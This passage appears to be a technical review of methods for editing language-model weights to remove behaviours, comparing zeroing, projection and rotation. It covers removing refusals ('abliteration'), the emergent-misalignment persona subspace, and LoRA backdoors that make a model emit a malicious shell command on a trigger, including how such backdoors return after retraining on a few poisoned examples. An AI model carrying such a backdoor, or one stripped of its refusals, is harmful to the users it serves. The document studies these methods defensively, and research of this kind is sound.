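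An ablation experiment on science questions gives some evidence about the rotation. Without the antisymmetry penalty, the model still scored 99.75% on the first set of questions it was meant to forget, compared with 0.05% for the full method. This is surprising because dropping a constraint gives training more freedom. When Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty but replaced the multiplicative update with an ordinary LoRA update, the model forgot the training questions almost as well. But after five requests, it scored 31.9% on unseen questions about the material it was meant to forget, compared with 10.3% for the full method.

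The algebra also shows that this update works differently from deletion. For any antisymmetric C, dᵀCd = 0, so

dᵀ(I + C)d = 1

An output that pointed along d keeps its full component along d and gains a perpendicular component. A true rotation by θ would shrink the component along d to cos θ times its original size. To the extent that the penalty succeeds, the model forgets because the edit adds new output that overrides the old answer, while the original output remains.

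## How precise the edits are in measured comparisons

Projection removes less from a neuron than zeroing does, but the size of an edit can be a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. Precision therefore has to be measured, and few published comparisons keep conditions equal enough to show which edit is more precise.

### What a fair comparison needs

A weak edit nearly always looks precise. Suppose one edit lowers a model's rate of toxic answers from 40% to 10% and its score on general tests by 3 points, while another lowers the rate to 25% and the score by 1 point. The second edit may be more precise, or only weaker. To find out, a researcher can vary the strength of both edits until they leave the same rate of toxic answers, then compare the drops in test score. The strength of zeroing depends mostly on how many neurons are zeroed. The strength of projection can also depend on the fraction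 α of the output along d that the edit removes.

*Thomson* compared Fisher-routed with plain ablation at equal suppression. Equal suppression matters less when one edit is better on both measures, as NEEDLE was, with the lowest attack success rate and the lowest KL divergence.

Researchers also need to test both edits on the same control tasks. They often use general knowledge tests, but an edit is more likely to damage abilities close to its target. After removing a backdoor that inserts fake API keys into code, for example, they should also test ordinary coding.

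KL divergence on ordinary prompts can reveal changes that such tests miss. If the original model gives token t the probability p(t) and the edited model gives it q(t), the divergence at one position is

sum over t of p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

and researchers average this over many positions. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edit changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.037, even though the model's first choice stays the same. But an average can hide rare damage. An edit that leaves 99% of prompts untouched and causes a divergence of 2 on the rest averages only 0.02.

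The last requirement is a random edit of the same size as the targeted one, which shows how much of the effect any edit of that size would produce. A targeted edit involves two choices, the components and the direction, and each needs its own control. One control applies the chosen direction to random components, and the other applies a random direction to the chosen components. The SWEET experiments lacked the second control.

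### Single weights, features and whole neurons

Zeroing can target single weights as well as whole neurons. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, while developing a training method that makes models forget skills or knowledge. They aimed to remove the ability to write Python from Pythia-14M, a very small model, while preserving its ability to predict Wikipedia text. One edit zeroed the MLP neurons that were most active on Python and least active on the Wikipedia text. Another zeroed single weights, each scored by multiplying the activation entering it by the activation it feeds into.

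Sondej and colleagues call the second edit "dramatically better" and conclude that neurons are too coarse a unit, but they give no figures. The two edits also used different scores, which may explain part of the gap. In pruning tests by Eswar and colleagues, pruning by average activation did far more damage than pruning by attribution.

An automatic search tuned each method over hundreds of trials. To limit damage, it rejected any trial that raised the loss on the text to be preserved by more than 0.05. However, it scored each method only after retraining the model on Python, so the scores mix how precisely a method removes the skill with how well the removal lasts.

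Neither edit became part of the final method, because ordinary gradient training located the relevant weights better. When Sondej and colleagues tuned the share of weights that this training could change, about half worked best, so selecting individual weights, a finer unit, did not make the edit smaller.

Training the MLP output matrices, where projection usually acts, contributed little to forgetting and did a lot of damage to the model's performance on other text. Training the matrix that feeds the neurons' activation function worked best. These updates were unconstrained, so the result may not apply to projection.

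*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FeatureErase, a method that uses features from a sparse autoencoder to choose what to zero. The researchers invented 1,500 private facts, such as a person's social security number, and wrote six versions of a question about each. They trained Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on these facts, then tried two ways of erasing the facts.

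The neuron-based method zeroes the whole output vector of each selected neuron. FeatureErase takes each selected feature's vector h in the space of neuron activations and zeroes weights in the same MLP output matrix at the positions c where |h_c| exceeds a threshold. This is more selective zeroing, not a projection, because it does not remove a direction from the neurons' output.

| | 2B, features | 2B, neurons | 9B, features | 9B, neurons |
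|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private fact no longer given | 81% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| Not given when the question is rephrased | 77% | 25% | 67% | 20% |
| Correct answers on unrelated facts | 60% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.128 | 0.366 | 0.082 | 0.234 |

FeatureErase scored best on every measure, so differences in how strongly the methods suppressed the behaviour do not explain its advantage at these settings. The neuron edit destroyed most of the model's answers about unrelated facts, yet rephrasing a question still recovered the private fact at least 75% of the time.

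The results show one setting per method, and a different number of neurons might have given a better balance. Chen and colleagues did not match the number of weights that the two methods zeroed. They also report the scores for unrelated facts without the unedited model's score, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers the edit caused.

The description of FeatureErase is ambiguous as well. In the text, it zeroes selected weights within a neuron's output vector. But the formula uses the feature's number as the row number, even though each layer has more features than the matrix has rows. The final equation leaves out the row, which would mean zeroing whole output vectors. If the software follows that equation, the comparison tests a better way to choose neurons, not a finer edit.

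Two studies of safety behaviour give some support for small edits. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the regions most specific to safety made up about 3% of a model's parameters when they looked at neurons and about 2.5% of its ranks when they looked at directions. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) found that ablating a sparse set of neurons preserved output quality better than adding a steering vector. This is not evidence against projection, which was not part of the comparison.

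### Random edits of the same size

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, compared projecting out a fitted direction with projecting out a random one in Llama-3.3-70B. The behaviour studied was asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The model did this on 42 of 100 everyday requests with a mildly objectionable premise, such as drafting an unkind message.

He split the prompts in half. From one half, he computed the mean difference between activations that led to a clarifying question and those that led to other responses. He then projected this direction out of the residual stream at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half, and repeated the experiment with the halves swapped. The table gives the number of clarifying questions among 50 responses.

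| | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

The fitted edit mostly removed clarifying questions rather than changing responses at random. In the first split, 14 prompts stopped producing a clarifying question and 2 started to. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. The directions from the two halves were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.82.

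The random edit changed the wording of 42 responses in the first split and 44 in the second. Jalal-Kamali takes this as evidence that the edit had a real effect on the model but preserved the behaviour. However, small numerical differences can change a long response, because one different token alters everything after it. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) ran an unedited model on a second computer, and only 70 of 150 answers matched the originals exactly.

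The fitted and random edits have the same rank, but the fitted edit probably changes the residual stream more. In a stream of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction holds about 0.012% of the squared length on average, and a direction along which the model's activations differ consistently probably holds more. A stricter control would remove unrelated directions that hold as much of the squared length as the fitted one. The experiment therefore shows that removing an arbitrary direction is not enough to change the behaviour. It does not measure what else the fitted edit damaged, because the comparison included no KL divergence or tests of general ability.

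Koltcov and colleagues controlled the size of their edits more closely. They gave an AI agent two tasks on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model for mathematics. In the first, the agent could change up to 131,072 weights to raise the model's score on one type of differential equation without lowering its score on two others. In the second, it had to zero as many MLP neurons as possible without lowering any of the three scores by more than 0.01.

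Both tasks used the same agent, model and data, and allowed up to 50 evaluations per run. But one task was to improve the model and the other was to shrink it, so the results cannot show whether zeroing or targeted editing removes a behaviour more precisely, though the controls are still useful.

The BLEU score measures how closely an answer's notation matches a reference solution. In the first run, the agent changed the output vectors of 64 neurons. The table shows the results on 50 second-order equations.

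| Edit | BLEU | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 88% |
| Agent's edit | 0.590 | 80% |
| Random changes to random neurons in the same layers | 0.463–0.468 | 82–86% |
| Random changes to the agent's neurons | 0.457 | 90% |

Random changes of the same size as the agent's barely moved the score, even in the same neurons, so the directions of the agent's changes were essential. Koltcov and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of neurons did not matter goes further than the controls allow, because no control applied the agent's directions to randomly chosen neurons.

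Chen and colleagues also removed random directions for comparison, in an experiment that changed activations rather than weights. Removing SAE features lowered the probability of the correct answer to a factual question by 73% in the smaller Gemma model and 78% in the larger one, while removing random directions lowered it by 5% and 3%. This comparison measures only how strongly each edit affects the target, so an edit that damaged all of the model's behaviour would also have scored well.

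### Damage that one measure misses

The agent's edit in the table raised BLEU without improving the mathematics. The model often wrote correct answers in a different notation from the references, such as subscripts without braces, and the edit made it use the references' notation. When Koltcov and colleagues made the same edit 1.5 times as strong, BLEU was still 0.542, well above the original score, but correct solutions fell from 88% to 40%.

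The neuron-zeroing task had a similar problem. Zeroing 22% of the MLP neurons lowered BLEU on second-order equations only from 0.461 to 0.457, but the share of correct solutions fell to 72%. Limiting the loss of BLEU did not preserve the model's ability to solve equations correctly, which most users of a mathematical model would care about.

The measures differed even more when the agent zeroed neurons in a task of naming the emotion in a short comment. The limit applied to a classification score based only on the probabilities of seven emotion labels. The table gives results on new comments.

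| Share of neurons zeroed | Change in the classification score | Answers that name one of the seven emotions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% |
| 14% | +0.025 | 29% |
| 21% | +0.020 | 2% |
| 55% | −0.001 | 7% |
| 55%, chosen at random | −0.071 to −0.080 | 0% |

The agent's three edits did almost no harm by the chosen score. But after two of them, the model hardly ever named one of the emotions when it wrote its own answer. The original model was close to chance on this task, so it had little ability for the limit to protect.

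The random row also shows how much the choice of neurons matters, as does the equation task. Zeroing a random 5% of neurons in every layer cut correct solutions from 88% to 48%, while zeroing two of the agent's selections, covering 12.5% and 15% of neurons, left 86% and 84% correct. Those two selections shared only 86 neurons, compared with about 4,700 for random selections of the same sizes. A model can therefore have several quite different sets of neurons whose removal has little effect on a particular test. That small effect does not show that a set has no other function.

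Choosing an edit by its score can also make it look more precise than it is. The agent chose its final edits using scores on 150 equations. Three of the eight final edits broke the 0.01 limit on new equations, and all three had met it on the original equations by less than the equivalent of one problem. Researchers who tune the number of neurons or the strength of a projection face the same risk, so they need separate prompts for the final comparison.

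### Changes in disposition after projection

An edit may also affect behaviour that looks unrelated to its target. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested this by comparing two open models with versions that someone else had edited to remove refusals. He asked all four models to forecast whether stocks on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. None refused, so any difference between an original and its edited version is a side effect.

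Four models each made five forecasts per week for each of 60 stocks over 18 weeks, giving 21,600 decisions in total. All four received the same analyst briefs and instructions, and had to state their confidence and write a short criticism of their own decision. Weekly stock movements are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models reflects an inclination more than skill.

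The table shows how the edited versions differed from the originals.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
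| Forecasts with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

In both families, the edited models were more optimistic, wrote longer self-criticisms, used fewer words of uncertainty and made more concessions. Average stated confidence rose in Qwen and fell very slightly in Gemma, although the share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.6 or less rose from 16% to 30%. The horizon changed only in Qwen, since both versions of Gemma chose one week almost every time.

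The optimism result has the strongest support. Fafuła registered it as a hypothesis before collecting the data, and it held both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. He also predicted that the original models would more often state a confidence of 0.45 or less, but almost no decisions in any version had a stated confidence that low. He finalized the list of uncertainty words only after the run, so he treats the result for those words as exploratory.

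The shifts do not seem to come from a general loss of ability. All four models always produced correctly formatted answers. The two versions of Qwen followed the detailed instructions equally well, but the edited Gemma was less likely than the original to name a specific event or price that would change its forecast (85% of the time, compared with 95%). When asked again about the same stock in the same week, all four models usually gave the same forecast, so Gemma's lower stated confidence did not make its decisions less stable.

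The experiment has no random edit of the same size for comparison, so the shifts may come from removing that particular direction or from any edit of that size. Both edited models came from the same source, which has not fully published its procedure, so they may contain other changes. All the decisions used one role and were in Polish. The extra optimism could also be a general preference for positive answers.

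Software differences can also look like side effects of an edit. In a first run, the edited Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded the data and repeated the run with the original template. An earlier pilot, which compared versions compressed by different methods, had suggested that the edit removed low-confidence answers, but the clean comparison found more of them in the edited Gemma. A fair test of two edits should therefore use the same numerical format and exactly the same prompt.

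### Zeroing, projection and rotation on the same components

None of the papers reviewed applies zeroing, projection and rotation to the same neurons or attention heads and compares the results. Chen, Cao and colleagues compare two forms of zeroing, and the random-direction experiment tests two projections. The studies of rotation mainly compare it with adding a vector to the activations.

A direct test could keep the components and the direction d fixed and vary only the edit. The edits below are matched at partial strength for neuron A from the first example, which has output vector (3, 4, 0), with d along the first axis. Each edit halves the neuron's output along d.

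| Edit at half strength | New output vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | (1.5, 2, 0) | 2.5 |
| Projection | (1.5, 4, 0) | 4.27 |
| Rotation | (1.5, 4.77, 0) | 5 |

Edits that produce the same output along d may still suppress the behaviour by different amounts, because later layers also use the rest of the vector and may compensate for what is missing. The researcher would have to adjust each edit until the behaviour occurred equally often, then compare KL divergence and performance on control tasks.

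The result would also depend on which components the researcher chose. Zeroing and projection are nearly the same edit for neurons closely aligned with d, so a test limited to those neurons could show no difference even if the two edits differed greatly for other neurons.

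## Whether the behaviour stays removed

Most of the comparisons so far tested models right after an edit. A model that scores low on a behaviour at that point may still have it and show it under other conditions. The behaviour may also return when someone fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose, or the model may relearn it from just a few examples.

### A disposition that survived three weight edits

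Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, can make it misaligned on unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf looked for its source in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning.

The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing a careful speaker. The difference in activations should therefore reflect how the model represents the speaker. SVD gave four directions for each of four subject areas, and the resulting subspaces had an overlap of 0.513, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance. Adding the leading direction to the original model's residual stream produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while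 a random vector of the same length produced none. The subspace can therefore cause the behaviour, but editing it out of the weights did not remove the disposition.

Nadaf judged the weight edits by the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, averaged over prompts. A successful edit should lower this margin.

One edit was meant to remove a standing bad disposition while keeping the ability to write a bad character on request. It projected out a direction for the disposition, after removing that direction's overlap with the ability. The margin on general questions fell by 0.23, and a similar margin for writing bad characters fell by 0.46. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, so there was no evidence that the edit targeted the disposition.

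Another edit projected the persona subspace out of three LoRA adapters that had made the model misaligned. This never reduced broad misalignment clearly more than it reduced the narrow behaviour the adapters were trained on. The subspace held only about 0.3% of the weight change. A random subspace of rank 12 in a stream of 5,120 dimensions would hold about 0.23% of its squared size, so the adapters seem to have written along the persona subspace little more than along any other. They could still activate it indirectly, by changing the inputs to components that already write along it.

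The last edit projected the subspace out of the output matrices in three of the original model's 48 layers. Nadaf then added the persona direction to the residual stream at those layers in increasing amounts. The margin started to rise clearly at the same amount as in the unedited model, and rose about 21% faster. Part of this follows from the algebra, because editing output matrices doesn't change how later layers read an added vector. In a more informative check, Nadaf estimated the persona direction again in the edited model. About 97% of its squared length lay in the subspace that the edit was meant to clear, which the unedited layers could still write to.

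Other weight edits might still work despite these failures. All three edits used directions estimated from activations, but misaligned adapters concentrate their changes in other directions. In one fine-tuning run, eight of these other output directions held 17% of the squared size of the relevant adapter matrices, about a hundred times the chance level. Nadaf never projected those eight directions out after training. The tests of the weight edits also measured only margins, not generated answers.

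Projection at run time did somewhat better. Projecting out the subspace at three layers reduced an already misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.9% to 17.7%. Projecting out a random subspace made no difference. The remaining misalignment may have reached the output by other routes, or the edit may have been too weak.

### Recovery during ordinary fine-tuning

An edit that works well at first may not last. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all their weights. One edit weakened refusals of harmful requests. The other shortened answers by strengthening components' outputs along a brevity direction, which is the partial projection described earlier with a negative α.

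The researchers followed each edit with two kinds of training, for 20 runs in all. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the models to copy example answers to general instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) taught them to write answers that a reward model scored highly. They did not design either dataset to reverse the edits, but about 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals. The table gives averages over the five models.

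| Measure | Original | After the edit | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

SFT undid an average of 69% of the effect on refusals, from 44% in Llama 3 8B to 100% in SOLAR-10.7B. RLHF undid only 2%. The brevity edit kept its full effect under SFT in the three Llama models, but SOLAR's answers returned to their original length and Qwen3-14B lost most of the effect. Qwen's answers were so short to begin with that this loss was only about 10 tokens.

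Glass and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data, which rewarded some refusals but seldom rewarded long answers. This explanation fits the averages but not the loss of brevity in SOLAR. They also did not vary the share of opposing examples, and the two kinds of training used different data, so we cannot conclude from the results that RLHF generally preserves edits better. The same SFT raised refusals from 60% to 79% in unedited SOLAR, so some of the apparent recovery in the edited model may be new learning.

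To find out whether training had reversed the edits, the researchers compared two weight changes. If E is the change made by the edit and U the change made by later training, the share of the edit reversed is

−⟨U, E⟩ / |E|²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The share is 1 if training exactly cancels the edit. It averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%, even in the runs where the behaviour came back completely.

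A model can still write along d when the share reversed is low. Suppose two neurons wrote 3 and 4 units along d, and the edit reduced both to zero. If training then gives them 0.4 and −0.3, they write along d again, but the share reversed is zero because 0.4 · 3 − 0.3 · 4 = 0. Something similar happened in the real models, where training changed the weights along d 2.9 times as much as along random directions, in a pattern nearly perpendicular to the old one.

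Glass and colleagues conclude that the behaviour returned through a route that bypasses the edit, but they did not identify that route. Small weight changes can have large effects, so the new weights along d might account for part of the recovery. Projecting d out again would test this, because any behaviour that remained would not depend on d. In either case, finding the edit still present in the weights does not show that it still works, so developers have to test the behaviour again after further training.

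### One direction per matrix or one for all

People share LoRA adapters online, and an attacker can hide a backdoor in one. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) tested whether projection removes such backdoors. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with rank-8 adapters on 168 weight matrices. The backdoor made the model output a malicious shell command when a prompt contained a trigger.

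For an input z, an adapter adds a multiple of BAz to a matrix's output. Fu and Gao ran 12 instructions with and without each of six suffixes, which gave 72 differences in BAz for each matrix. They used SVD to find the leading direction u of these differences and replaced B with (I − uuᵀ)B.

Projecting out a separate direction for each matrix cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0%. Using one direction for all matrices with the same output size left the rate at 24.2%, or 9.6% when the researchers matched the size of the edit. The average cosine between the shared direction and the separate ones ranged from 0.08 to 0.14, depending on the output size. Projection removes a fraction cos²θ of the squared length, so the shared projection typically removed less than 2% of it along a matrix's own direction.

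This comparison puts shared directions at a disadvantage. In each layer, only two of the seven adapted matrices write to the residual stream. The others produce queries, keys, values and the inputs to neurons, so their output coordinates do not mean the same thing. Fu and Gao did not report testing a shared direction on only the two matrices that write to the residual stream, where it makes the most sense.

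The separate directions also reduced attack success to 0% in other Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters and in InternLM2.5-1.8B. They failed in Spark-X2.6-4B, where the rate fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%. The backdoor there seems to use all eight ranks of the adapter, so removing one direction is not enough.

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The adapter's matrix B stretches some directions more than others, so many changes to the prompt produce output differences near B's leading singular direction. Adding polite suffixes such as "thank you" gave almost exactly that direction, and projecting it out reduced attack success to 0%. But the edit removes whatever the adapter writes most strongly, even if it is harmless. When Fu and Gao applied it to a clean adapter that had taught the model to give short replies, the average reply grew from 56 to 119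 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

### Relearning from five examples

Fu and Gao then merged each edited adapter into the model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows attack success after one and two passes through those examples (epochs). The first-epoch loss measures how badly the model predicted the malicious answers, so a low value means that the model began this training closer to producing them.

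| Starting point | Before retraining | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, one direction per matrix | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Two-sided projection, one direction | 0% | 48.7% | 100% | 1.719 |
| Two-sided projection, six directions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
| Six directions, plus benign anchoring | 0% | 0% | 25% | 2.646 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
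| Benign adapter | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

Pruning the adapter's rank channels did no better than projection, and attack success returned to between 92% and 100% after one epoch of training. Most of the results are based on only 12 test prompts, so each prompt changes the success rate by 8.3 percentage points.

The clean base model never had the backdoor but learned it completely in two epochs, so relearning it in two epochs is not evidence that an edit left anything behind. However, the projected model reached 100% in the first epoch, while the clean model stayed at 0%. This is evidence that the projection left something behind, which saved an attacker about one epoch of training on five examples.

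Fu and Gao also report that NEEDLE left attack success at 58.3% before any retraining, but their formula differs from NEEDLE's. They orthogonally projected out only the part of the backdoor direction b that is perpendicular to a protected direction. This leaves a share of b's squared length equal to the squared overlap between the two directions, which averaged 55% in their experiments. NEEDLE's constrained edit leaves no output along b. Fu and Gao also protected the adapter's main clean direction instead of refusals, so their result is weak evidence of how NEEDLE performs as designed.

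#### Why the projected direction can come back

Their gradient argument concerns further training of the same adapter. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient with respect to B along the removed direction u is then proportional to the average of

(uᵀg)(Az)ᵀ

Projection changed B, but the gradient along u depends on A, which still responds to the trigger. If writing along u would help to produce the malicious answer, the first training step starts to restore the component that projection removed. Fu and Gao found a non-zero gradient along u in all 168 matrices. On average, this direction accounted for 3.47% of the squared gradient, 31 times the share expected for a random direction.

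This shows that projection does not block relearning, but it does not explain why relearning was so fast in the table. The tests in the table merged the adapter first, so A no longer existed as a separate matrix. When Fu and Gao set B to zero and kept the poisoned A, the merged model behaved like the clean one. Relearning was fast because of what remained of the product BA. After one direction was removed, the trigger's effect on the adapter's output was still 58% of its original size, which was enough to help the new adapter even though the remaining effect no longer triggered the attack.

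Removing more directions from both sides gradually eliminated the head start. As the number of directions removed rose from one to six, the remaining effect fell from 58% to 12%, and attack success after one epoch fell from 100% to 0%.

#### The random-rotation control

The benign adapter, trained on 1,000 clean examples, resisted the backdoor better than the clean base model did. Its weight change was more than twice as large as the poisoned adapter's, so size alone might have explained the resistance. To test this, Fu and Gao multiplied each B matrix in the benign adapter by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which kept the size and singular values of BA but scrambled its output directions. Attack success after two epochs rose from 41.7% to 100%, so the resistance depended on the output directions.

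A first-order approximation explains why. If G is the gradient of the loss on poisoned examples with respect to the weights, adding a benign change ΔW changes that loss by about ⟨G, ΔW⟩. After a random rotation Q, this term is zero on average, because Q and −Q are equally likely.

After a random rotation, the poisoned adapter lost its head start and behaved like the clean model, although the rotation deleted nothing. This was a control, not a proposed defence, because a random rotation also scrambles the adapter's useful outputs.

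#### The two-sided remedy

The proposed remedy projects six directions out of B's output side and six out of A's input side in a single step. On its own, it has little advantage over discarding the adapter. It removes about two thirds of B by size and gives a perplexity of 24.11, close to the 24.59 of the model with B set to zero. Both models stayed at 0% after one epoch. In InternLM2.5-1.8B, the backdoor returned fully after one epoch despite the remedy.

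Benign anchoring fills the six vacated ranks with the leading directions of a clean reference adapter, made perpendicular to the outputs the edit kept. Perplexity fell to 6.54, and attack success after two epochs fell to 25%. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three runs, attack success was 43%, about the same as with training on 1,000 clean examples. The anchoring step needs no training itself, but it requires a reference adapter that has already been trained. When that adapter was trained on only 100 examples, attack success in the larger test was 81%. A third epoch fully restored the backdoor in every version.

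### Projection during training

Researchers can also apply projection during training to stop the model learning the behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues introduced one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), researchers first compare the model's activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run. They split the differences into directions, using either principal component analysis (SVD on centred data) or a sparse autoencoder, and select those that represent the unwanted concept. They then fine-tune with these directions projected out of the stream at selected layers. If P is the projection and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected stream, the gradient with respect to the stream before projection is Pg, which has no component in the removed subspace. Training therefore gets no signal to increase the concept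 in the stream at that point. Projecting B once, as Fu and Gao did, leaves such a signal in place.

Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by an order of magnitude, according to Nadaf. But their method can find the directions only after a finished fine-tuning run has produced the misalignment. Nadaf avoided this by using the persona subspace from the original model. The table shows the results of fine-tuning on reckless financial advice. The last column is the share of answers on financial questions that showed the trained behaviour.

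| What training projected out | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace, from the stream | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank, from the stream | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Nothing, with only the output matrices trained | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona subspace, from the gradient of the output matrices | 26.6% | 81.9% |

Projecting the persona subspace out of the residual stream prevented broad misalignment completely, but the model also failed to learn the behaviour in the training data. Giving reckless advice may depend on that subspace, in which case no edit could remove the subspace and keep the advice. The result is also hard to interpret because the same alignment score was used to measure both broad misalignment and the trained behaviour, so anything that made all answers more aligned would lower both.

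A model fine-tuned on a harmless task under the same projection still scored 100% on that task, but this figure relies on the same score and only 39 answers. Nadaf did not test general abilities or whether the model could still portray a bad character, so any loss of capability remains largely unmeasured. The random subspace is a weak control because it probably carried much less of the stream than the persona subspace did.

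Projecting the subspace out of the gradient had no effect on misalignment. This stops the trained matrices from changing along the subspace, but the model can still use the subspace in its activations. Nadaf had slightly more success blocking the eight output directions where misaligned adapters concentrate their changes. Doing this during training lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace, but misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. It also lowered the margin for writing bad characters on request from 9.31 to 3.50.

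Other ways of discouraging a direction during training have worked less well than projection. Nadaf cites one experiment in which a penalty on misalignment features worked at first, but misalignment returned in a second epoch. In another experiment, researchers subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction during training, and misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the subtraction pushed the residual stream in the opposite direction and that training compensated for this. Projection sets the component along the direction to zero whatever its size, so training cannot offset it at that layer. In Nadaf's projection experiment, misalignment was still only 0.02% after a second epoch.
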